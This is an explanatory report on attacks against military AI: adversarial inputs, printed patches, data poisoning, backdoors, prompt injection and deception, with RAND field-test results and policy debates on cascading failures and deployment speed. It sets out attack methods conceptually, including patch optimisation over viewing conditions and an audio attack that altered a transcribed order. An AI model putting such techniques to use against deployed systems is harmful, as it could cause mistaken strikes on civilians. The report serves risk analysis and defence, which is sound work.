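# Adversarial attacks, data poisoning and deception against military AI, and how one exploited failure could spread

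## How military AI systems work and where they can be attacked

Armed forces now use machine-learning systems to find targets, sift intelligence and advise commanders. In an adversarial attack, an enemy tries to make these systems give wrong answers. The enemy can manipulate what their sensors pick up, tamper with the data used to train them, or plant false evidence, as in traditional military deception. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, describes the wider field of adversarial machine learning as the study of attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine-learning systems.

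Machine-learning systems can fail or be hacked like conventional software, but they have a further weakness: they can run exactly as their engineers intended, on hardware no intruder has touched, and still give the answer an enemy wants. In a single weapon, this may waste a missile or cause a strike on the wrong truck. The larger worry is that one exploited weakness might mislead a whole command if its forces run the same model in many places or pass one system's output straight to the next.

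### How a model learns, and why it can be confidently wrong

An army might use a detector, a model that finds and names objects in images, to find vehicles in drone video. People first gather images and add labels that mark where each vehicle is and what kind it is. The model is a long formula with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a program feeds an image through the formula, compares the output with the label, and computes the loss, a number that grows with the size of the mistake. It then adjusts each parameter slightly to lower the loss, and repeats the process over the whole collection many times. The finished model is then deployed, and receives new images that nobody has labelled.

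A common loss for a model that sorts pictures into classes is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the right class. On a picture of a tank, the loss is about 0.1 if the model gives "tank" a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if it gives "tank" a probability of 0.1. Lowering the average loss raises the probability of the right label on the training pictures, but it does not make the model depend on the features a person would call tank-like. If most of the tanks in the training pictures stand on churned mud, using the mud to identify tanks also lowers the loss.

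The model's confidence can also be misleading. Such a model usually turns its scores into probabilities that add up to one across the classes in its training data. If those classes are tank, truck and car, the model has to divide the probability among those three even when the picture shows a combine harvester, and it can easily give tank 97 per cent. That figure reflects where the picture falls relative to boundaries the model learned from its training pictures, and nobody has checked where those boundaries run for pictures very different from the training pictures.

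The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a study for the US Air Force, gives the example of a model that will not be accurate in below-freezing weather because its training data included none. Models also cannot reliably detect when an input lies outside their training data, so they can give wrong answers without warning. Dirt on a sensor, a slow change in the landscape or an update to a sensor's software can cause milder versions of the problem.

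All of that can happen without an enemy, but an attacker can exploit the same weakness with an adversarial input, which is crafted to make a trained model give a wrong answer. The attacker starts with a picture *x* that a model *f* classifies correctly and searches for a change *δ* such that *f*(*x* + *δ*) is a different class. The attacker also keeps *δ* too faint for people to notice, or confines it to something printable, such as a patch. NIST lists well-known civilian cases, including stop signs that vision models classified as speed-limit signs and people whose glasses caused a security system to misidentify them.

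A detector can make two kinds of error. A false positive is an alarm with no target behind it, and a false negative is a target that the detector misses. Operators choose how high a score must be to raise an alarm, and a choice that reduces one kind of error usually increases the other. When targets are rare, even a low rate of false positives can produce more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 vehicles pass a camera and 100 of them are missile launchers. A detector that catches 90 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other vehicles produces 90 correct alarms and 99 false ones. An enemy may try to cause either kind of error. A false negative hides a launcher, while many false positives use up ammunition, frustrate operators and can put civilians under fire.

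### Military uses in late 2026

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to run image recognition on drone footage that analysts had no time to watch. People labelled at least four million pictures of military objects to train its models. Similar models sort radar and radio signals by the equipment that emitted them.

Image recognition now helps steer small attack drones. It lets a drone store an image of a target and stay locked on as the target moves, even after jamming has cut the link to the pilot (Institute for the Study of War, 2025). Of the nearly two million drones that Ukraine put on contract in 2024, only 10,000 definitely used AI guidance (Breaking Defense, 2025). Such drones had become much more common by July 2026, when autonomous attack drones were battering Russian supply lines, according to *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Trench Art, 2026).

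Guidance over the last stretch of a drone's flight raised hit rates from 10 to 20 per cent up to 70 to 80 per cent, according to figures that The Decoder took from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. As a result, one or two drones were often enough where eight or nine had been needed. One company sells the guidance module for $50 to $100. The hit rates come from interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers, so they are closer to working estimates than to trial results.

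CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* treats full autonomy as an aspiration and describes human oversight of engagement decisions as critical. However, Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays an unconfirmed report that Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight in a test around mid-2024.

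Decision-support systems summarise information and propose assessments, targets or courses of action to a human who decides. The best known is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. The US company Palantir supplies it. It combines separate data streams and intelligence for commanders and speeds up targeting. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that its users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited it with helping US forces to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the campaign against Iran. That is about 340 a day, but the figure does not show how many of those targets Maven proposed. In October the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands, according to Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*.

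Other armed forces are adopting similar systems. Palantir's software in Ukraine combines data from satellites, drones and other surveillance in a single environment, according to The Insider's *General AI* (2026), and Ukraine lets partner companies train their models on real data from the war. *The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) lists Russia, China and Israel as adopters of AI decision support, and says Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target US bases.

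General language models, the kind behind consumer chatbots, are the newest type of military AI and have spread the fastest. The Pentagon opened a portal called GenAI.mil in December 2025, and by August 2026 it offered versions of Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok. All three are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data, according to Vincent (2026) in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, and the ChatGPT version supports document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration.

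Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, gives an official count of 1.7 million users among 3 million personnel, with about half a million using the models almost daily. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reports a higher count. On either figure, most of the workforce has tried the tools. Staff have also built 100,000 agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task in several steps. Officials plan to put the most advanced models on secret and top-secret networks as well. Using these tools for staff work carries risk even though it looks harmless next to targeting, because supply estimates and draft plans also go to people who make decisions.

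### A targeting chain and the ways into it

An invented example makes it easier to see where attacks enter the chain from sensor to weapon. A drone's camera, the sensor, films a road at dusk, and a detector marks one vehicle as a missile launcher. A sensor fusion system, which combines evidence from several kinds of sensor into one judgement, then adds a radar track and a language model's summary of intercepted messages. The vehicle goes onto a list of proposed targets. An officer, the human approver, reads and approves the entry, and the firing unit, a rocket battery, receives the coordinates. In real systems these steps are less distinct, and a product like Maven covers several of them.

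Besides adversarial inputs, there are four other ways to attack this chain, including data poisoning and backdoors. Data poisoning corrupts a model's training data so that the model learns something false or harmful. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, planted in a model, that stays inactive until a particular trigger appears in the input, such as a symbol on a vehicle's roof.

Prompt injection works on language models and on vision-language models, which take in images as well as text. These models receive their instructions and the data they process in one stream, so they can follow a sentence that an enemy plants in the data as if it were an instruction. Deception leaves the model unaltered and feeds the deployed system false evidence, such as decoys, false signals or false documents.

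| Attack | Where it enters the chain | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial input | At the sensor; the error appears in the detector | Control over something the sensor will record, plus some knowledge of the detector or of a similar model |
| Data poisoning | Before the chain runs, in the training data of the detector, the fusion system or the language model | A way to insert or alter training examples |
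| Backdoor | In training or in a supplier's model; the trigger comes later, through the sensor or a document | Influence over the training data or the model, and later a way to present the trigger |
| Prompt injection | In messages, documents or images that a language model reads for the fusion system or the target list | A way to place text where the model will read it |
| Deception | At the sensor, or in the intelligence that reaches the fusion system and the approver | The means to stage evidence; no access to the model |

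NIST notes that backdoor attacks that rely on poisoned data are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the data the model receives in use. Simple poisoning requires control of only the training data, which attackers may be able to reach because engineers often start from public datasets. The National Academies point out that an adversary can also tamper with the data engineers later use to retrain a model for new conditions. Battlefield footage used for training, for example, shows scenes that the enemy partly arranged.

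Adversarial inputs and deception overlap more than the table suggests. An inflatable launcher that would fool a human observer is deception, while a printed pattern that means nothing to a person and works only because of a particular model's learned parameters is an adversarial input. An enemy could combine the two by printing the pattern on the inflatable. Both are forms of what strategists call a counter-AI operation, a military operation meant to make an enemy's AI fail or mislead. China's People's Liberation Army has doctrine on such operations.

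What an attacker can do depends heavily on how much they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model and can calculate which change to the input will raise its error most. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's inner workings. Researchers use this term both for attackers who can submit inputs and read the model's answers and, in the strictest case, for those who cannot submit any inputs.

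An army will rarely let its enemy do either, so an attacker has to build the attack against a substitute model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the real one. Transfer is possible because models that learned from similar data often depend on similar patterns. The army may also lose its secrecy if a drone carrying the model comes down intact in enemy-held territory, since whoever recovers it may then be able to mount a white-box attack.

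Ordinary hacking is an alternative to all these attacks. In 2023, the National Academies judged that the most likely risks to a military AI system come through cyber access to its data, model, software or output. In the invented chain, an intruder on the network could add an entry to the target list instead of using painted patterns. Language models have since spread through staff work, and an attacker can inject a prompt without breaking in if staff give the model the document that contains it. The judgement still seems sensible for the camera and the detector. Physical attacks matter most where the network is well defended, because an enemy can alter the scene in front of a camera without access to the network.

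### Two routes from a local failure to a wide one

Suppose the vehicle listed as a launcher was actually a milk lorry. The battery destroys it and kills the driver. So far, the failure is confined to one chain on one evening.

An exploited failure can spread because other systems share the flaw. If two hundred drones carry the same detector, a roof pattern that makes one drone mistake a lorry for a launcher may cause the same error in all of them, even though the drones pass nothing to one another. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Three detectors that each miss a target one time in ten will all miss it one time in a thousand if their errors are independent, but three copies of the same detector looking at the same picture will all miss it one time in ten.

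Consolidation makes the worse figure more likely. The Pentagon's AI chief said Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). Armed forces that depend on a few suppliers may also find the same flaws in different products.

A failure can also spread from one system to another in a cascade, in which each failed part causes others to fail. For example, the false launcher enters the fused picture, planning software reroutes a convoy to avoid it, a commander moves a second drone to search the area, and by evening a language model's summary lists launcher activity on that road as a fact. The systems may share no code, and each may process its input correctly. The error spreads because of tight coupling, a connection between parts so quick and direct that a fault in one reaches the next before anyone can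 step in.

Common-cause failures and cascades need different remedies. Buying detectors from several makers reduces the chance of a common-cause failure but does little about a false report that has already entered the shared picture. A compulsory pause between the target list and the battery slows a cascade but does not remove a blind spot shared by two hundred identical detectors. The two kinds of failure can also combine. If several drones with the same flaw report the lorry as a launcher, fusion software that counts their reports as independent evidence will raise its confidence with each one.

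Systemic risk here means the risk that a local failure disables or misdirects a whole system of connected parts. These parts include people and military units as well as software, and the largest systems include two opposing forces that react to each other's moves. Whether a failure is systemic depends on how far it spreads, not on how many people it kills. A fault that stops an air-defence network from telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones is systemic even before anyone fires, whereas a mistaken strike on a crowded market can kill dozens of people and remain a local failure.

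## The main views of the danger

Most people who study military AI accept that an enemy can make a learned model give wrong answers. They disagree about whether an enemy would bother to do this, and about what armed forces should do now. Four views cover most of the debate. The first is that learned models have a new weakness that is hard to repair. The second is that armies have cheaper ways to fool each other. The third is that the main danger lies in the connections between automated systems, and the fourth is that it lies in falling behind a rival.

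### A weakness that is hard to patch

Writing for policymakers, Lohn (2020) argued in *Hacking AI* for treating attacks on models as a new kind of security problem. He wrote it at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research organisation at Georgetown University.

A programmer who finds a bug in ordinary software can usually rewrite the faulty line. In a learned model the fault lies in the parameters, and Lohn writes that even the best-trained models have a "seemingly infinite supply" of imperfections. Developers can train a model to withstand one kind of attack, but the protection is narrow. A defence against attackers who limit the average change to each pixel may fail against those who limit the largest change to any pixel. Retraining a model also costs more than finding a new attack. Lohn compares the problem to flaws in hardware, which are much harder to fix than flaws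 in software.

Lohn demonstrated the weakness on a photograph of Healy Hall, a building at Georgetown. A common image classifier labelled it a castle with 85.8 per cent confidence, a reasonable label because the classifier had no category for universities. After changes that a person would struggle to notice, the classifier labelled it a triceratops with 99.9 per cent confidence. He made many versions of the attack in one afternoon. Each took at most 20 lines of code and ran in about a second.

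Lohn had an exact copy of the classifier, and he likens this to designing camouflage after recovering a crashed spy drone. Without the copy, he would still have had a good chance of making other classifiers mislabel the building, but it would have been harder to make them choose "triceratops". The difference matters in war because any wrong label may be enough to hide a missile launcher, but an enemy who wants a milk lorry to pass for a launcher needs a particular one.

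Lohn's other main argument is that attackers need little or no access to the victim's network. Adversarial inputs and poisoned public data can reach a model from outside it, while a conventional hacker has to get inside, where defenders can watch for intruders.

Lohn imagines a system that decides each month's shipments from past demand. An attacker poisons its records so that, whenever more than 10,000 screws go to Kazakhstan, the system halves the next month's shipment of tank oil to Syria. The attacker can then cause a shortage of tank oil in Syria by sending extra screws to Kazakhstan.

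*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, applies this reasoning to the models that governments now take from outside sources. Defence and intelligence agencies often fine-tune large, general-purpose public models by training them further on their own data. An adversary who corrupts a public model can therefore influence a classified one without breaching a classified network, and the same corrupted model may end up in thousands of other systems.

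Hershkovitz also stresses that the effects of data poisoning can stay hidden until a trigger appears. If the trigger is a pattern on enemy vehicles or a kind of radio interference that occurs only in conflict, peacetime tests will not reveal the problem. The attacker often spends little, while the defender has to pay for detection, verification and repair.

Neither Lohn nor Hershkovitz wants armed forces to give up machine learning. Lohn assumes attackers will compromise some components, so he looks for protection in the system around the model. A car that misreads a stop sign can still stop if its laser detects crossing traffic or its software is programmed to anticipate a stop sign at a junction. Hershkovitz advises agencies to assume some poisoning will happen and to prepare procedures for working with outputs they cannot fully trust.

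### Cheaper ways to fool an army

Sceptics accept that the attacks work in a laboratory, but they point to what an enemy would have to know and build to use one in war, and ask whether the same effort would achieve more elsewhere.

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, studied attacks that try to hide objects from the Pentagon's models. They found many of these attacks infeasible to design and deploy in a real operation, although the academic literature suggests that most of the Pentagon's AI systems are in constant peril. The attacker needs too much knowledge of the model and often has no practical way to deliver the attack. Older methods that do not exploit the model can be cheaper, more practical and often more effective.

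To hide the hypothetical launcher on the road at dusk with a printed pattern, for example, its crew would need a good guess about the detector. The pattern would also have to work from the drone's height and angle, in poor light and under a layer of dust. A net or a barn would hide the launcher without the crew knowing anything about the detector, and would also hide it from the officer watching the video. The crew could also set out decoys or jam the drone's link to its pilot. Ordinary hacking is another option, and the National Academies judged cyber access to be the most likely risk.

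Zhang and colleagues at RAND found less risk than academic research implies, though still some. They looked only at attacks that cause false negatives, so their finding does not cover poisoned data or false alarms. They recommend sensor fusion and other measures that would make an attack require far more resources.

Some critics think researchers have been studying the wrong problem. The usual standard counts a network as robust if it still classifies a certain share of altered test images correctly. According to *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), it is unclear how this standard applies to deployed vision models, which attackers can target with other methods.

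In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer and colleagues proposed a test for studies that claim to be about security. Every such study assumes rules about what the attacker knows and may change. To pass, researchers would have to give at least one convincing example, preferably from the real world, of a situation in which those rules would apply. For instance, a rule that the change must be too faint for people to see makes little sense for an attack on a camera that nobody is watching.

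Experience in civilian security also supports the sceptics. Typical white-box attacks use gradients to find the most damaging change to an input. In their 2023 paper *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues from universities and industry could not identify an attacker who had computed gradients to craft a real-world attack, according to a summary in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023).

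*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar argument about software that watches networks for intruders. A real attacker cannot see such a model's gradients and has no ready way to submit test inputs, so the most practical attacks are simple changes made blindly. An army that has captured an enemy drone does not face these limits.

### Automated systems that fail together

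Eckersley (2018) wrote the white paper *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage* for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, soon after Google announced that it would leave Project Maven when its contract ended. He thought the greatest danger lay in interactions between deployed automated systems, which he expected to be too complex to model and liable to catastrophic failures. He expected these problems within one army and even more so between opposing armies, whose systems could start a conflict by accident as they reacted to each other. He also considered adversarial inputs and poisoned data serious enough that armed forces should avoid machine learning wherever an enemy could influence the input.

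This kind of failure can happen without an attacker, although an attacker could cause it or make it worse. Eckersley pointed out that an attack on shared code scales easily. Someone who can seize control of one drone with an automated targeting system may be able to seize every drone that runs the same code.

Eckersley and others who hold this view often cite the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 per cent of its value in minutes. According to Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), US regulators first attributed the crash to a program that completed in 20 minutes a sale that would normally have taken several hours, and to high-frequency trading programs that reacted in ways that drove prices down fast. Prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and an enforcement official said he was significantly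 responsible for one of the conditions behind the crash. The crash may therefore have been partly an accident and partly the result of an attack.

Stock exchanges now use circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too quickly. More than 1,000 tripped on one day in August 2015. Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, points out that war has no regulator who can call "time out". In Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), he called the military equivalent a "flash war". Eckersley added that people can generally recover from cascading failures in finance and communications, but may not be able to once automated systems have fired on aircraft or missiles.

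Scharre's 2016 report explains why automation can make failures more damaging even within one army. The damage a faulty system can do depends on how dangerous its task is and how long it runs before a person can correct it. If a weapon needs approval before each engagement, its operator has a chance to stop it. A fully autonomous weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition, and other weapons of the same type could be doing the same. Scharre draws on normal accident theory, which holds that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems. An enemy can also cause failures by hacking the system, feeding it false data or exploiting its predictable behaviour.

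Competition could lead militaries to remove the people who might step in. In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Scharre recalled that Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, had asked how the United States would respond if its competitors used machines whose decisions were bad but faster. Scharre fears that each side would hand over more decisions to machines to keep up, although he expects the full shift to machine-speed warfare to take several decades. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania warns, however, that human intervention could sometimes worsen an escalation by complicating it.

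Scharre and Eckersley recommend different remedies. Scharre prefers to combine automation with a human who can halt the weapon. Eckersley wanted armed forces to keep machine learning out of target selection, fire control and most command and intelligence work, and to use it for tasks such as logistics, repairs and defensive cybersecurity. He also wanted rival armed forces to agree on limits. He warned against letting an algorithm's recommendations shape people's choices, which is how decision-support systems such as Maven work.

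### The cost of falling behind

People who hold the fourth view think the greater danger is that a rival will put AI to military use first. The clearest official statement of this view comes from the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War (2026). On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued its AI strategy as a memorandum to senior leaders. Under the heading "Speed Wins", he told them that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

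Alignment usually means how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend. Hegseth did not define the word, and his memorandum does not discuss adversarial inputs or poisoned data, so it is a matter of interpretation whether the sentence also covers models that an enemy has manipulated. His orders, however, affect how much checking a model receives before people use it:

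- The department's AI office must arrange with suppliers to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release.
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not set by statute.
- Officials must remove "blockers" in several areas, including testing and certification, and weigh risks "as if we were at war".
- One of the strategy's seven leading projects will develop AI agents for work ranging from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

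The argument for this policy is partly that waiting also carries risks. While an army spends another six months testing a tool, its soldiers have to fight without it, and a rival may already be using something similar. Hegseth said new models were getting smarter and more robust every day, which would make an old model a liability too. He also expected faster adoption to speed up learning. Small teams would give tools to operators, collect their feedback within days and push out updates "faster than the enemy can adapt".

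On this reasoning, speed could itself protect against attack. An enemy might spend months building a pattern that fools one detector, and by then the army may have replaced that detector. Hegseth ordered modular designs so that the Department of War can replace components as quickly as commercial companies do. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, summed up the policy as "Speed defines victory in the AI era" in its *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*.

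Scharre fears a flash war but defends part of this case. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), he wrote that the strategy "rightly focuses on speed" and blamed slow adoption on bureaucracy, purchasing rules and military culture rather than on worries about ethics.

He described the dangers of delay in Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). In April 2026, the best freely available models, many of them Chinese, were only about three months behind the leading American ones. Armed forces take years to adopt new technology, so this lead gives the US military almost no advantage. The advantage depends instead on which military learns to use AI most effectively.

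But Scharre wanted testing to speed up as well, because soldiers will not use tools they distrust. After Patriot air-defence systems shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, the US military effectively took the Patriot offline for the rest of the invasion of Iraq.

### Where the views are compatible

Lohn also co-wrote the RAND study, which appeared two years after *Hacking AI*. The two works are consistent, because a weakness can be nearly impossible to remove and still be hard to exploit in war. Lohn had written in 2020 that the difficulty of delivering an attack would vary by case. The works differ more in emphasis. *Hacking AI* predicted that attacks on models would probably become common, whereas Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks to hide objects pose less risk than the research suggests.

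Their remedies also overlap. Lohn's redundant components and RAND's sensor fusion both make the attacker defeat several sources of evidence at once. Lohn also wanted designers to prevent cascading failures, which is close to Eckersley's concern. The sceptics' view is compatible with Eckersley's too, since automated systems could fail together even if no enemy used an adversarial input.

Hershkovitz and Hegseth both fear losing speed. Hershkovitz warns that even a suspicion of poisoning can lead commanders to slow down, overrule their AI tools or abandon them, which gives an adversary the advantage. Hershkovitz wants agencies to check early where data and models come from, while Hegseth wants them to remove requirements that delay deployment.

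Eckersley and Hegseth disagree most sharply. Eckersley wanted agreements between rivals and research on predictability to come before any use of machine learning in the kill chain. Hegseth has ordered the development of AI agents for the kill chain.

### The questions that divide them

The table lists eight disputed questions and the answers on which the views depend.

| Question | What each view depends on |
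|---|---|
| Do adversarial inputs fool military sensors outside the laboratory? | Lohn's warning needs them to work cheaply enough for an enemy to use them. Zhang and colleagues need older methods to remain the better choice in most cases. |
| Can poisoned training data reach a military model and stay hidden? | Hershkovitz needs a yes to both parts. The Department of War needs checks that catch most poison within its 30-day schedule. |
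| Is deceiving a machine different from deceiving a commander? | Lohn and Hershkovitz need a yes, because they regard the weakness as new. The sceptics need familiar tricks to work on machines as well. |
| Can one flaw make many systems fail together? | Eckersley, Scharre and Hershkovitz need a yes. The Department of War needs shared flaws to be rare, or updates to arrive before an enemy exploits them. |
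| Can one error spread through connected systems? | Eckersley and Scharre need errors to spread faster than people can stop them. Lohn's remedy needs designers to be able to contain them. |
| Do people and organisations catch the error in time? | Scharre's preference for human approval needs a yes. Eckersley's warning about decision support needs people to follow bad recommendations too often. |
| Could an exploited failure start or widen a war? | Eckersley's greatest fear and Scharre's flash war both need a yes. The sceptics' view does not depend on the answer. |
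| Can testing and defence keep up with the attacks? | Lohn expects a no for defences inside the model and has more hope for the system around it. Scharre's support for speed needs a yes. |

The Pentagon's case could still hold if several of these questions had unfavourable answers, because it depends on whether failures would do more harm than delay. Hegseth gave no estimate of either harm. A supporter of the strategy could accept that some attacks will work and that some soldiers and civilians will die as a result, and still argue that losing a war to a faster rival would be worse. Isolated failures would probably not change that supporter's mind, but they might reconsider if there were a realistic chance that one exploited flaw could disable a whole force or start a war.

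## Do adversarial inputs fool military sensors outside the laboratory?

Adversarial inputs sometimes fool sensors outside the laboratory, but the successes so far have been at short range and against civilian models. Printed patterns have confused a car detector from 60 metres overhead, and a patterned umbrella has drawn consumer drones to within half a metre of the person they were following. Adversarial attacks were much less effective in the 2022 RAND tests, the sceptics' best evidence.

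### From a formula to a printed pattern

Training lowers a model's loss by adjusting its parameters. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the picture to raise the loss. If *x* is the picture, *y* its correct label, *f* the model and *L* the loss, the attacker looks for the change *δ* that will

maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*), with the size of *δ* no greater than *ε*.

The limit *ε* keeps the change small, for example by capping how much any one pixel's value may change. For a printed patch, the limit is on area instead, so the attacker may make any change but only inside a rectangle. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label lowers the loss for that label.

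Tiny changes to an image can fool a model because they add up. A 32-by-32-pixel image in three colours consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose, to simplify, that the model's score for "tank" is a weighted sum of those numbers, each between 0 and 1, with weights of plus or minus 0.1. Moving each number up or down by 0.01 at random typically shifts the score by about 0.06, because most of the changes cancel out. An attacker who knows the signs of the weights can choose the direction of each change so that they all move the score the same way, shifting it by about 3.

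An adversarial attack depends on many small changes to an image lining up with the model's parameters, so blurring or recolouring the image can disrupt the attack. An enemy who cannot edit the pixels in a drone's camera has to print the pattern, put it in the scene and hope that enough of it survives in the camera's image.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured some of these losses. When they printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours, the printed colours were about 46 per cent less vivid than those specified. Distance also removes detail. If each pixel of an aerial image spans 5.6 centimetres of ground, a two-metre patch designed as a grid of 256 by 256 cells covers only about 36 by 36 pixels. In an image taken 70 degrees away from straight overhead, a flat roof appears squashed to about a third of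 its length. Glare and shadow change the colours further.

Attackers can plan for changing viewing conditions by simulating them. They choose a pattern *δ* that maximises the average of the model *f*'s loss, *L*(*f*(*T*(*x*, *δ*)), *y*), where *y* is the correct label for the picture *x*. The average is taken over many conditions *T*, each of which places the pattern in the picture at a different size, angle and brightness. The resulting pattern usually works fairly well in many conditions instead of perfectly in one.

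The printer's limited range of colours was less of an obstacle than it seems. In their main comparison, Shrestha and colleagues tested two patches that differed only in their permitted colours. Restricting a patch to colours the printer could produce made it more effective against three of six models that label every pixel of an image, and less effective against some other models.

### RAND's tests

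Zhang and colleagues imagined US forces searching for a valuable enemy asset with cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications. They assumed the enemy had to change something physical, and they tested each kind of sensor separately.

The team began with a small experiment on what an attacker needs to know. A simple model learned to sort tiny pictures into ten kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and ships, and got 73 per cent right. The team then attacked the model, varying the attacker's knowledge across five levels.

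| What the attacker knew | Model's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the parameters (white-box) | 8% |
| The training data and the model's design | 10% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| Neither (black-box) | 18% |

Random guessing would score 10 per cent, so keeping the model secret did little to protect it. However, the black-box result probably overstates the attacker's ability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the attacker's substitute model closely resembled the target because the pictures were so alike. The attacker could also edit every pixel directly, which is impossible with a printed pattern.

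The team then tested the attack outdoors, driving a Jeep through desert and scrub with printed patches on the vehicle or along its route while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They had full knowledge of the three detectors they were attacking. The patches had cut detection almost to zero in digital tests, but in the desert they stopped working once the drone was above about 100 feet (30 metres), because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. At 100 feet, in the examples the team published, the detectors still picked up the Jeep but split it into two objects.

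The detectors were poorly suited to the task, since two had not been designed for desert and one often misclassified the Jeep as a building. But patch size would be a problem even with better detectors. A surveillance aircraft may fly at 25,000 feet and view a target sideways from many kilometres away. Zhang and colleagues estimated that a patch would then have to be at least the size of a football field, which is too large for anything that moves.

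That argument is weaker for the small attack drones that have spread since 2022. They fly low and then straight at the target, so a pattern that is blurred at 300 metres may be clear at 20 metres, although it would then have little time to work.

For radar, the team studied corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes that bounce a radar pulse back to its source and show up as bright spots. They simulated the reflections and added them to radar images of ten types of military vehicle. A reflector at the centre of each vehicle cut the detector's mean average precision from 57 to 32 per cent. This score reflects both how well the detector finds vehicles and how well it identifies them. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. After the team retrained the detector on images with reflectors, it scored 56 per cent. Reflectors also make a place conspicuous, which might prompt someone to inspect it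 with a camera.

An army will retrain a detector to resist an attack only if it knows the attack is happening, and when an attack makes the detector miss things, there is no alarm to investigate. Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks, but how long it takes to notice the attack depends on luck and on how often people spot-check the results.

Their work on intercepted speech supports the sceptics for a different reason, which is that ordinary degradation of the recordings did more harm than an adversarial attack. A speaker-recognition model identified voices in Mandarin recordings with 82 per cent accuracy. Accuracy fell to 70 per cent under an adversarial method that adds inaudible static, to 56 per cent with ordinary static, and to 32 per cent when the recording's sampling rate was lowered. Cutting the sampling rate by just 10 per cent seriously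 reduced accuracy, although people could not hear the difference.

The comparison is a little unfair, because the adversarial method was built to fool transcription, not speaker recognition. It fooled transcription software almost every time in digital tests. The team altered a recording of "we plan on retreating" so that the software transcribed it as "continue forward", while a listener heard no change. The method needed full knowledge of the model and failed over a radio link, but the radio added so much noise that the software could not transcribe the unaltered recordings either. Zhang and colleagues thought newer audio attacks might be close to practical use, and they were more worried about these than about attacks on cameras or radar.

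They argue for sensor fusion because a printed patch does nothing to a radar or a radio receiver, but they did not think a majority vote among sensors was enough. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its software had changed its classification of her at least six times in 5.6 seconds, discarding its record of her movement each time. A better system would keep track of an object even while its sensors give conflicting evidence of what it is.

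### How long a 99 per cent attack hides a vehicle

Zhang and colleagues also argued that a patch would fail on a moving vehicle even if it worked 99 per cent of the time. In video running at 30 frames a second, a detector that finds the vehicle in one frame out of 100 does so every 3.3 seconds on average, and good software could join those sightings into a track.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that errors are uncorrelated from one frame to the next, an assumption stated in a note in the study. Consecutive frames of the same vehicle are nearly identical, so a pattern that fools the detector in one frame will probably fool it in the next.

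If each error or sighting instead lasts for a time *t* before conditions change enough that the next result is independent, the average wait for a sighting is roughly *t*/(1 − *s*), where *s* is the probability that the attack succeeds. With *s* at 0.99, the wait is RAND's 3.3 seconds if *t* is one frame, 100 seconds if *t* is one second, and about 17 minutes if *t* is ten seconds. A drone that watches the road for two minutes is practically certain to detect the vehicle under RAND's assumption, but has about an 11 per cent chance if errors last ten seconds.

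RAND's own desert test suggests that errors do persist, because whether the patches worked depended on the drone's height, and a drone that holds its height keeps giving the detector much the same view. For the same reason, Shrestha and colleagues treat repeated views of one parked vehicle as statistically dependent and base their margins of error on the number of vehicles rather than images.

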